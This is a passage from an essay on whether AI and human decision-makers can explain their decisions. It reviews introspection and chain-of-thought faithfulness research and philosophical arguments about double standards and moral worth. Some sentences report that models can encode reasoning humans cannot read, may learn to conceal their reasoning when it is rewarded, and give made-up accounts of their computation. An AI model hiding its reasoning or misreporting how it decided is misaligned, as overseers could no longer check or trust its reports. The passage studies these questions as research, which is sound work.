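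*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which a model's written reasoning tended to reflect how it reached its answer when it needed that reasoning to perform well. But the paper also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

The situation in hint tests is nearly the opposite, because the hint gives the model the answer and it doesn't need to reason. Mirtaheri and Belkin (*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, 2026) could predict from a model's activations, before it wrote any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as good as those of a language model that read the whole chain of thought. So the low scores in hint tests are good evidence about questions that a model can settle at once, but not about long calculations.

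A loan decision is probably one of the quick questions. The logistic regression at the start needed one weighted sum, and a large language model can weigh a dozen facts without writing anything. The bank can test this by having the model decide the same applications with and without a chain of thought. If the decisions hardly differ, the model didn't need the written reasoning to reach them, and the text could be a rationalisation.

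Mistakes also sometimes show that a model's written reasoning is incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the correction. The correct figure must have come from a computation that the text doesn't record.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may not mean what it appears to mean. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt, who showed that models can encode reasoning in text that human readers can't interpret. If the model needs the text, the text carries information the model uses, but a reader still has to establish that this information is what the words ordinarily mean.

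### The wrong explanation of a correct sum

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two routes running in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked like a memorised table and gave the last digit as 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

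Barez and colleagues class the model's account as incomplete, but it seems worse than that, because the researchers saw no sign of carrying. They can't rule out carrying entirely, since their tracing method captures only part of what a model computes. Most likely, the model learned to add from one kind of training example and to describe addition from another, and nothing in training connected the two. Its account would fit most people who gave that answer, as would the students' reasons for naming Tide.

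### Planting a concept in the activations

Most of a model's accounts of its own decisions are harder to compare with the underlying computation than its account of a sum. In 2025, Lindsey, at Anthropic, therefore put a known state into a model and tested whether the model reported it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls this concept injection. To get a pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations when the prompt asked about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

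Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time in tests with 50 randomly chosen words, using the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. By the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which is far below its detection rate of 20 per cent.

Lindsey ran several controls to test simpler explanations. The injected patterns did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which suggests that the reports didn't come from a general tendency to say yes. A report counted as a success only if the model said it detected an injection before naming the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Random patterns were less effective, and produced reports in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much higher strength.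 Finally, Lindsey invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so that a model inclined by the pattern for bread to write about bread could do so without claiming to detect a thought about it. The model still detected 18 per cent of the injections.

Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He asked the model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. If he injected the pattern for bread into the activations before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word, and gave a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The model's claim therefore depended on an earlier internal state, as a memory of an intention would, but the reason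 it gave was made up.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) dispute how much the main result shows. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, they point out that a model could succeed by detecting that something is unusual, without detecting anything about its activations in particular. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, and left the activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two open models that had otherwise behaved like Claude, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could attribute the effect to the prompt instead, they couldn't tell the two situations apart. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models Lindsey had used, so his result may be stronger than theirs. But the criticism matters to anyone who wants a model's reasons, because detecting that something is unusual explains little about a decision.

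Research on the mechanism partly supports them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Google's Gemma3-27B to components that respond to many kinds of disturbance and shut off later components that would otherwise produce a "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate machinery. When the researchers removed the direction in the activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model's failure to report its internal state may thus partly reflect how it was trained to describe itself.

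Smaller models do worse. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the computations of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. Yet a simple classifier that read the activations could tell whether a model had been altered, with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75 per cent in another, and a model Ferrara trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain state" that changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable where its answer formed, but the model almost never reported it more often than in control trials.

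### Reporting the weights behind a choice

These experiments didn't ask models why they had chosen one option over another. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer by asking models how much weight they gave each attribute. Morris, one of the paper's authors, had asked people choosing homes a similar question. The method came from Betley and colleagues, who had trained models to seek or avoid risk and found that the models could report the tendency. Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth might prefer low ceilings and dislike natural light. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each chooser, without including the weights in the training examples.

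To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each chooser and estimated the weights from those choices. The estimated weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each attribute. As a control, they also asked the original models, which hadn't had this training. The original models' reports correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the learned weights, so common sense about flats was almost no help in guessing the weights.

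The researchers then trained the models to report the weights of half the choosers and tested them on the other half. They also tested preferences they had not planted, such as which cereal the models predicted Jean Valjean would choose.

| Who reported the weights | What they chose | Correlation with actual weights | After training in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Planted preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 |
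| GPT-4o mini | Planted preferences | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Preferences not planted | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | Preferences not planted | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| People | Homes | 0.80 and 0.86 | not tested |
| People | Films | 0.57 | not tested |

A correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in its weights, and 0.74 means about 55 per cent. Plunkett and colleagues consider the trained models similar to people, but the comparison is rough. The human figures are averages of a separate correlation for each person, while each figure for a model pools 500 attributes from 100 choosers. Guessing also worked much better in the human study, where even observers did fairly well. The models' results for planted preferences are therefore more impressive than those for unplanted ones. The unplanted preferences, such as what a model assumes Jean Valjean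 wants from a cereal, are largely common sense, and common sense may be enough to report them.

It's also unclear whether the models introspected at all. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training the models on choices may have given them both a set of weights and a disposition to describe those weights correctly. Such a disposition would be useful, but the descriptions could become inaccurate if later training changed the weights without changing the disposition.

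Other experiments come closer to the human study's comparison with observers. In one, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first from a record of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better. But Singh and colleagues note that it could have done so by simulating its response, much as someone might predict which flat she would take by imagining the choice. This would give an accurate prediction without revealing the reasons. In another study, models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities for sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes from such findings that models can have this kind of access to themselves on some tasks, but not universally or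 reliably.

### How people and models compare as witnesses

People have some evidence about themselves that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. As far as anyone has shown, models have much less evidence of this kind. Researchers asked models to report their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. The models' answers followed the style of the text they had written rather than the actual setting, so anyone reading that text could have made the same guess.

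A loan officer may still remember an application a month later, if imperfectly, but a language model that receives the applicant's question in a new conversation has no activations left from the original decision. Unless the bank has kept the chain of thought, the model has only her file and the outcome, so it must infer why a model like itself would have refused her. It will also tend to offer the reasons a person would give, because it learned to explain from people's writing, even if the real cause would never influence a person.

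A loan officer and a model both have incentives to sound reasonable. The officer may hide a prejudice from the bank or from himself. The model may have no such motive, but if raters prefer explanations that cite debts to ones that cite an address, training will favour citing debts, whatever caused the refusal. Developers can instead reward accurate reports in cases where they know the truth, as Plunkett and colleagues did. However, many researchers consider it unsafe to reward a leading model's chain of thought directly, because the model may learn to conceal its reasoning instead of changing it.

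Models differ from people most in how others can check their explanations. Psychologists can change what a person sees, but they can't place a chosen concept in his brain and ask whether he notices. Researchers can do this with a model. They can also edit its written reasoning or compare its account with a natural language autoencoder's description of its activations. A simpler check is available to the bank. If the model says it refused the applicant because of her debts, the bank can remove them from her file and run the model again. An officer rereading the file may remember his first decision, but a model can make each decision with no memory of the last.

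## Whether machines should be held to a stricter standard than people

Loan officers and language models can both give an applicant reasons that had little to do with her refusal. It may therefore seem unfair to reject a model because nobody can say why it decides as it does, while people go on deciding with no better account of themselves. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, turned this complaint into an argument about regulation. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates it in three steps:

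1. Opaque machines are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the demand that opaque machines be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore, the demand is mistaken.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to ask more of machines has to reject one of them.

### Explaining decisions by beliefs and aims

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanations but object to the kind that official bodies were asking of machines. No court asks a judge to describe the activity of her neurons, but in 2018 a House of Lords committee declared it unacceptable to deploy a system that substantially affected someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate.

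Zerilli and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to describe the explanations people do give. One can explain what something does by its physics, by how its parts work together, or by what it believes and wants. Dennett calls the third approach the intentional stance. Suppose Mary stays at home on a Saturday night. An explanation in terms of her brain cells would be endless and useless. It is enough to know that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. Zerilli and colleagues think a judge's reasons for a sentence have the same form as Mary's reasons for staying in, but involve more beliefs.

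For a machine, the nearest equivalent is a statement of which facts counted and how much, or of what would have changed the result. Zerilli and colleagues give examples from car insurance. One explanation marks each fact about a driver with plus or minus signs to show how it affected her predicted chance of an accident. From another, she learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. Methods applied from outside the machine can already produce such explanations, so Zerilli and colleagues conclude that machines can meet the standard that people meet.

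They also think people set a low standard. They quote a researcher who says a well-groomed young person has a better chance than an unshaven one of getting a loan from a human credit checker. Judges sometimes settle on a fair outcome and then search the precedents for support.

Whether machines are as transparent as people depends on whether their stated reasons can be tested. A bank can test a model's reasons more easily than a loan officer's, but if it has to take an unaided account on trust, an officer who compares written files will probably give a more reliable one.

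Two more recent defences place less weight on operative reasons. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that access to an algorithm's inner workings is not the best way to secure fairness, trust or the ability to contest a decision. *Justifiability and AI* proposes that people should write justifications after the decision, citing considerations that really favour it. But if a bank doesn't know why its model refused an applicant, it could write an excellent justification based on the applicant's debts when the actual cause was the applicant's address. The proposal does require the justification to cover the process as well as the outcome, which is hard without some knowledge of the operative reasons.

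### Whether people live up to their stated reasons

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people are not always as opaque as machines. He accepts that they often misreport why they did something. But someone who gives a reason commits herself to acting on it, and other people will criticise her if she doesn't. If a recruiter rejects one candidate for lack of experience and then hires another with equally little, her colleagues will want to know why. She therefore tends to make her stated reason true by acting on it from then on, even if it began as a rationalisation.

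Peters contrasts her with a model that predicts reoffending. Suppose age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the model relies on ethnicity, and a separate explanation program reports that the model relies on age. The report will stay false until a programmer notices, because the explanation program can't alter the model. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason. He knew of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

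Some of his evidence comes from follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. People tricked into defending a face they had not chosen tended to choose it later. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, false feedback led people to defend a political view opposite to the one they had first given. The change could last a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the new view.

These results show that people's later choices fit the choices they have defended, but not that they fit the reasons they gave. Someone who praised a face for its big eyes may pick the same photograph again without caring any more about eyes than before. As evidence that people also act on their stated reasons, Peters relies mainly on the observation that people rarely accuse one another of inconsistency. But an applicant sees only her own refusal, and an officer's colleagues would have to compare many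 files to notice that he always talks about debts but is harsher on people with a certain accent. Even if he later starts to act on the reason he gave, that doesn't help the applicant he has already refused for a different reason.

A defender of the double-standard argument can also reply that a model that doesn't change will decide consistently without any need for self-discipline. If the bank's network would have accepted the applicant this week with no late payments, it will accept an identical application next week, and nobody can guarantee that a loan officer would do the same. This is a good reply when somebody has checked the counterfactual by running the model, but it holds only until the bank retrains the model.

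Peters had in mind a decision model with a separate program to explain it. When a language model both makes the decision and explains it, the reasons it has already written can affect its later answers in the same conversation. Some developers also train models on written principles, which might make a model's stated reasons and its conduct match more closely across conversations. If this works, Peters's contrast is weaker for such models.

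It remains, though, because a general tendency to follow principles is not a commitment to the particular reason one applicant received, and the model handles the next application in a new conversation that doesn't include that reason. Training might also teach a model to recite a principle without acting on it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had apparently added another way. The bank could test this by collecting the reasons the model gives for a thousand decisions and checking how well they predict the next thousand. Running the same test on its loan officers would provide the comparison that Peters found missing.

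Peters also argues that an unexplained human judgement may have good reasons in its history. A doctor may recognise an illness at once but be unable to say how, because she learned the signs from textbooks and teachers years ago and has since forgotten the lesson. Other doctors, however, examined the reasons for her judgement. A network's patterns usually have no such history. Peters admits that people can absorb prejudices in the same way, so an expert's intuition deserves this kind of trust only if her training was sound and she learned mostly from it.

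Peters doesn't demand full transparency from machines. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) points out that even science done entirely by people can't eliminate the risk of a wrong conclusion.

### Courts, appeals and written judgments

Jocelyn Maclure objects that the double-standard argument compares a machine with a person deciding alone. In Peters's summary, Maclure holds that institutions govern human decisions through legal norms and social checks, which can make up for the limits of individual minds. A judge, for example, has to write a judgment, which lawyers can challenge and a higher court may overturn.

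Canada's Supreme Court defended the duty to give reasons in R. v. Sheppard, which The Walrus calls a landmark on judicial accountability. If courts don't express their reasons, Justice Binnie wrote, "the judged are prevented from judging the judges". Stated reasons can serve this purpose even when they aren't the judge's real ones. If a judge made up her mind because she disliked the defendant, an appeal court can still check whether her stated reasons support the verdict, and quash it if they don't.

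Known social norms can also help explain a human decision, even when the person who made it can't. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that an explanation people find in a decision-maker's surroundings may be as good as one she gives them. For example, an outsider might discover that everyone at one branch of the bank distrusts the self-employed because the branch once lost money on them.

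Zerilli and colleagues reply that these checks are weaker than they look. Appeal courts often have to give permission before they hear a case. They interfere with a judge's discretion only within narrow limits and are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility. Committees and juries have to produce justifications, but others may not examine them closely. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let someone into a photocopier queue if she said she had to make copies, which explained nothing, than if she gave no reason.

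Institutions can be imperfect, as these examples show, and still make a difference. A better reply for the defenders is that a bank can surround a model with the same institutions. It can let applicants appeal to an officer who has the power to overrule the model and must give written reasons. How much this achieves depends on what information the officer has. An officer who has only a score must either decide the case afresh or accept the score. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* warns that people often find it difficult to work with an unexplained system, so an accurate model can make the final decisions worse. It also argues that explanations help an institution make the right changes to a faulty process.

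Da Silva, who writes about medical AI, thinks the public may be owed reasons for the use of an opaque system but not an explanation of each output. A hospital could provide those reasons by citing the results of a clinical trial. The results would give a patient grounds to accept the hospital's use of the model, but no way to challenge the model's output in her case.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

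Hill grants that machines are as transparent as people but argues that we should still ask more of them, because of what their opacity may hide. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments and work in much the same way, so people have a good idea of what a human decision-maker will and won't do without knowing how brains work. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and serve different goals. Zerilli and colleagues quote a remark that scientists can observe someone ducking when a bat swings towards his eyes but know little about how his brain produces the movement. Hill replies that ducking is also stable, safe behaviour that everyone shares.

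Hill's extreme example is a machine that follows its instructions in a strange way and turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would choose to do. He also gives the everyday example of discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues had argued that biased machines are no reason for a stricter standard, because people are biased too. Hill answers that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas machines may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. The bank's network, which penalised late payments almost only in one district, is a modest example. An auditor who knew how loan officers usually discriminate might compare districts but not think to look at late payments and addresses together.

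Familiarity may help less than Hill suggests, since lenders kept redlining for years even though everyone involved understood racial prejudice. His argument also supports asking for more evidence about machines, which need not mean more transparency. The bank could test its network on many more combinations of facts, or use it only for small loans. This is the defenders' best reply, and it works well when tests can cover the cases that matter, but tests may miss harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million cases or only outside testing. Knowing something about the reasons that actually produce the machine's decisions might then be the only warning.

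Hill doesn't think machines deserve suspicion just for being machines. He says there might be no relevant difference between people and AI if there were one kind of AI that changed as slowly as people do and had been observed for a long time. He also wouldn't entrust decisions to new kinds of humans who changed as fast as AI and might be as indifferent to other people's concerns. By this criterion, a credit model that a bank has left unchanged for ten years needs less scrutiny than a language model that its developer replaces every few months.

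### Two situations that call for a higher standard

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue that in two kinds of situation, people should require more transparency from algorithms than from one another.

Sometimes the details of an algorithm's design determine the outcome and are needed to explain it. One example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. A program that adjusted the angle of the aircraft relied heavily on a single sensor. The sensor failed, and the program pushed the nose down. In the language of beliefs and aims, the program "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This account omits the fact investigators most needed to know, that one faulty sensor was enough to cause a disaster.

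Design can help explain human behaviour too. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention people who swear involuntarily because of a neurological condition, which explains the swearing better than any intention does. But scientists often can't give such explanations for people, because they don't know enough about how the brain produces beliefs and intentions. Engineers can examine and change an algorithm's design much more easily, so they are more responsible for it. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore hold algorithms to a higher standard by default, though other considerations may override it, such as the loss of a powerful but opaque model.

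The crash supports a narrower conclusion than this default. The program was ordinary software, so its makers could say exactly how it used the sensor. Nobody can explain the patterns inside a large network that precisely. A defender can add that "it relied on one sensor" is a short explanation that anyone can follow, not the excessive technical detail that Zerilli and colleagues object to. Zerilli and colleagues could accept this explanation with a small change to their theory.

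The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call a proper black box, an algorithm whose "reasons" nobody can get at, so that nobody can give a genuine explanation in terms of beliefs and aims. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 pixel values. One of the features on which its answer depends might be

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this number. Another program might offer an approximate translation, but nobody could check whether it was faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only an explanation of the network's design remains, and that people have no choice but to impose a double standard on such systems.

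A stricter standard for machines seems unnecessary. If nobody can explain a network's decisions even as well as people explain their own, the network already fails the standard that people meet. Demanding the network's design instead would produce something like the bank's printout of 1.2 million weights.

The defenders reply that the inputs to a loan model, unlike pixels, mean something. "With no late payments, you would have been accepted" can be true and useful whatever the features in the middle layers represent. Günther and Kasirzadeh answer that such a statement may not predict the model's other decisions. They are right, since late payments barely affect the score of someone outside the district. The statement is enough for the applicant, but an auditor needs to know more. Since 2021, methods such as natural language autoencoders have also made some activations easier to interpret,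 although their descriptions still include false claims.

Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in passing that people's right to privacy is another reason to treat them differently from machines. Even if a scanner could read a loan officer's prejudices from his brain, the bank would wrong him by using it without his consent. Inspecting the network's activations wrongs nobody in that way. This reason to accept less transparency from people would remain even if people and machines were equally opaque and predictable.

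### The same error in every decision

A loan officer with a strange prejudice affects the few hundred people whose files reach him. A model with a similar fault affects everyone who applies, and if several banks buy the same model, an applicant can't escape by going elsewhere. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse one in twenty applicants who would have repaid. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a particular good applicant is

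(1/20)⁵ = 1 in 3.2 million

If all five use the same model and the same data about her, the figure is one in twenty. Real loan officers share many prejudices, so their errors overlap and their figure lies somewhere in between.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also affect millions. A supreme court's ruling applies to everyone in similar circumstances, and a head of government can send an army to war. They think transparency should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. They want regular checks on performance when the stakes are high, but a certificate of competence may be enough when the stakes are low.

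This is a good principle, but in practice it leads to stricter demands on many machines. More depends on a model that decides 100,000 applications a year than on an officer who decides 500. A better comparison is the bank's written lending policy, which also applies to every applicant. People can read a lending policy, find a bad rule in it and object before it has affected anyone. They can no longer do this if the bank replaces the policy with a network, even if the network's explanations of individual refusals are as good as the officers' were.

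Scale also has an advantage, because an auditor who finds an error in one model can have it corrected for everyone, whereas she would have to examine a few hundred loan officers separately. But somebody has to look for the error and know where to look.

Some people argue that machines should be held to a stricter standard because nobody can dismiss, fine or imprison an algorithm. Zerilli and colleagues answer that penalties exist because people have motives to behave badly, which algorithms lack. That may be true of the bank's network, but the bank has motives. It may prefer not to find out that a profitable model is unfair, and regulators can fine it.

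### Why people think they understand judges

Most people who object to opaque algorithms have probably not compared them carefully with human decision-makers. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested whether people merely feel that they understand other people better than algorithms. In three experiments with about 400 Americans each, some participants read about a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter evaluating video interviews, or a radiologist diagnosing arthritis from scans, and others read about an algorithm doing the same job. All participants rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them first had to explain the process in detail and mark any gaps in their knowledge, which usually makes people less confident.

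| Who or what decided | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the process lowered the ratings for people much more than the ratings for algorithms. For the judge and the radiologist, the remaining difference between person and algorithm was small enough to be due to chance. For the recruiter, it was still 0.8 points.

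Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that a judge does much the same. In another experiment, they told some participants that predicting reoffending is easy for ordinary people, and others that it is very difficult. Among those told it was easy, ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points after they tried to explain his process, and ratings for the algorithm fell by 0.72. Among those told it was difficult, ratings fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm. Participants' confidence about how they would decide themselves correlated more strongly with their confidence about the judge (0.76) than about the algorithm (0.48).

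In a further experiment, some people were asked to think about how they differed from a radiologist before rating how well they understood one. Their average rating was 3.25, about the same as the ratings for an algorithm. The average was 4.17 among people who had not done this.

The experiments help explain why the public asks for more transparency from algorithms, but they don't show that the public is wrong to ask. A belief can be correct even if people hold it for a poor reason, and Hill's argument about fast-changing systems would stand even if nobody felt they understood judges. Bonezzi and colleagues also measured only how well participants thought they understood, not whether they could predict a judge's decisions. Someone who can't describe a judge's reasoning in detail may still know that he will treat a long criminal record as worse than a short one. The participants had no information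 about how either kind of decision-maker worked, whereas a bank's auditor would have some.

Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that stricter transparency standards for algorithms may harm society if the algorithms are more accurate than the people they replace. Zerilli and colleagues, by contrast, concede that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because regulators should try to bring out the best in machines. Which view is right depends largely on how much accuracy a lender loses by using a model that people can understand, and that varies from one set of records to another.

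People mistakenly believe they understand how judges and recruiters decide, which is also a reason to examine human decisions more closely. The double-standard argument assumes that the transparency people now provide is good enough. If it isn't, a bank could treat people and machines alike by requiring more transparency from its loan officers.

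## Doing the right thing for the right reasons

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even children who wouldn't notice if he cheated them. He does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant agreed that the shopkeeper does the right thing, but thought the act had no moral worth, meaning roughly that he deserves no moral credit for it. *Moral Worth* (Arpaly, 2002) separates the moral desirability of an act from its moral worth. A loan officer who judges applicants solely on their finances, but only because the bank audits his files, is like the shopkeeper.

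The shopkeeper's price is fair because the child pays what the goods are worth, as anyone else would, but he charges it for the sake of profit, which doesn't justify it. He would presumably cheat if it paid. But even if his customers compared receipts so eagerly that cheating never paid, making him perfectly reliable, his honesty would still be a side effect of his interest in money.

### Two accounts of moral worth

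*Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) describes two main positions on which motives give an act moral worth. The one closer to Kant is that an act has moral worth if and only if the person does it because it is right. Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits defend the other, that the person must do it because of the features that make it right. *From duty for the right reasons* quotes Arpaly's condition that the person act "for the reasons for which the action is right". If a woman pulls a child out of a pond, she gets credit on the first view for doing it because it was her duty, and on the second for doing it because the child was drowning.

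The accounts seem to disagree about Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. He has grown up among slaveholders and believes he is wronging Jim's owner, but he can't bring himself to turn Jim in. The first account seems to give him no credit, because he doesn't think he is doing right. On the second, whether he deserves credit depends on what stops him. According to a study guide from Oxford University Press, Arpaly considers two readings of Huck, either as a bad boy who does good by accident or as a good boy with imperfect moral knowledge. Metapsychology's review of her later book, *Unprincipled Virtue*, explains that she praises Huck because his action shows that he responds to moral reasons, despite his racist beliefs.

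Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, defends a version of the first account that requires both a concern for doing what is right and the knowledge that the act is right. A defender of this view could say that Huck is kind but deserves no credit for this particular act, or that he knew it was right but could not admit it. Arpaly's reading is more natural. Huck's act is wrong by the reasons he states but justified by the reasons he acts on, so anyone who judged him by his own explanation would think too little of him.

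Sliwa's requirement of knowledge helps with cases where someone does the right thing by luck. Suppose a woman sincerely wants to do right and believes that her horoscope tells her what is right. It recommends generosity, so she gives a stranded traveller his fare home. She acts from duty, but she does the right thing only by luck. Sliwa can deny her credit because a belief based on a horoscope isn't knowledge, and Arpaly can deny it because the horoscope isn't what made the gift right.

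A harder case for Arpaly's account is a man who pays a traveller's fare because the traveller is stranded, but would also have paid it if he had known that the traveller was going home to beat his wife. He acted on a good reason but would have ignored a stronger reason against paying, had there been one. People disagree about whether this reduces the credit he deserves, but it certainly affects how much anyone should trust him in similar cases.

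### Can a machine act for reasons?

The bank's network has no concept of right and wrong, so it can't act from duty. Arpaly's account asks for less, but the agent must still act for a reason. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval, can't do even that. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, restates their conclusion: deploying such weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions as well as people do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

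1. Whoever decides whether a person lives or dies should decide for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states. On one theory these are a belief and a desire, and on another an attitude that something counts in favour of the act.
3. The weapons have no such states.
4. So even a weapon that picks the right target doesn't do so for the right reasons, which is an objection to deploying it.

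To support the first premise, Purves and his co-authors imagine a soldier who enlists because he wants to kill people of a race he hates, but obeys the rules and shoots only legitimate targets. They also imagine a sociopath who fights by the rules but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would object to an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy, even if the soldiers never broke a rule. Purves and his co-authors think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath. They accept that the objection can be outweighed, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

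They also argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules can't exercise it. This argument is less convincing for trained models, because nobody writes down the patterns they follow.

Simpson thinks the argument about reasons is unsound. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* objects that it compares machines with ideal soldiers. Real soldiers sometimes act from hatred or revenge, and a machine that can't act for a wrong reason may be preferable to a person who will only probably act for a right one. The same could be said of the bank's network, which doesn't act from hatred either. But a model can learn from decisions that other people made out of hatred. If past lenders treated one district harshly, the network may continue to do so without any such motive.

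The paper also considers whether a weapon's behaviour might directly express its commanders' reasons. If so, people could ask whether those reasons were good. This approach works well for rules somebody wrote, but less well for patterns nobody chose, like those in the bank's network.

The third premise is also harder to defend now than it was in 2015. Purves and his co-authors were thinking of weapons with narrow abilities, which couldn't diagnose an illness from its symptoms or pass for a person in conversation. Language models can do both. They may have beliefs if a belief is any internal state that guides behaviour in the right way, but they may not if beliefs require consciousness, for which there is no agreed test.

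Two of the three philosophers, Purves and Jenkins, later acknowledged with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics of autonomous weapons have had difficulty explaining why it should matter much whether a machine or a human soldier kills someone.

### Changing one feature at a time

A bank can test whether its model responds to the right reasons without settling whether machines have beliefs. A weaker notion of responding to reasons requires only that a system's decisions change when morally relevant features change and stay the same when only irrelevant ones do. One could test the shopkeeper the same way by sending him a tourist he will never see again. If he overcharges her, he was responding to the value of his reputation.

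Suppose a tester tries this on the bank's network, which refuses anyone with a risk of default above 20 per cent. She starts with the refused applicant's file and changes one entry at a time:

| Change to the file | Should it matter? | Network's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% | Refused |
| No late payments | Yes | 12% | Accepted |
| Address outside the district | No | 14% | Accepted |
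| Application sent on a Tuesday | No | 31% | Refused |

The network responds to the late payments, as it should, and ignores the day of the week. But it also responds to the address, so it fails.

The result depends on the file she starts from. If she had used only the file of someone with no late payments who lives outside the district, changing either fact would have moved the score by one point, and she would have concluded that neither mattered much. So she needs to start from many different files.

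Another problem arises when two facts are each enough for a refusal. Suppose an applicant has heavy debts and a recent bankruptcy. Removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, so a tester who looks only at decisions might conclude that neither counted. She has to remove both at once to see their effect. With 200 facts in each file, there are 19,900 pairs, which a computer can easily test, but groups of three or more soon become too numerous to test.

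If a language model reads the applicant's letters, the tester must also keep the file consistent. She can't delete the late payments from the bank statements but keep a letter that apologises for them.

Someone must still decide which features ought to matter, because the test doesn't determine this. A lender who thinks the address is a fair predictor would mark the third row as a pass. The test also measures how the model would behave in other cases, whereas moral worth depends on why someone acted in this one. The man who would have paid a violent traveller's fare would fail the test, even though he acted for a good reason.

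### Moral performance and moral competence

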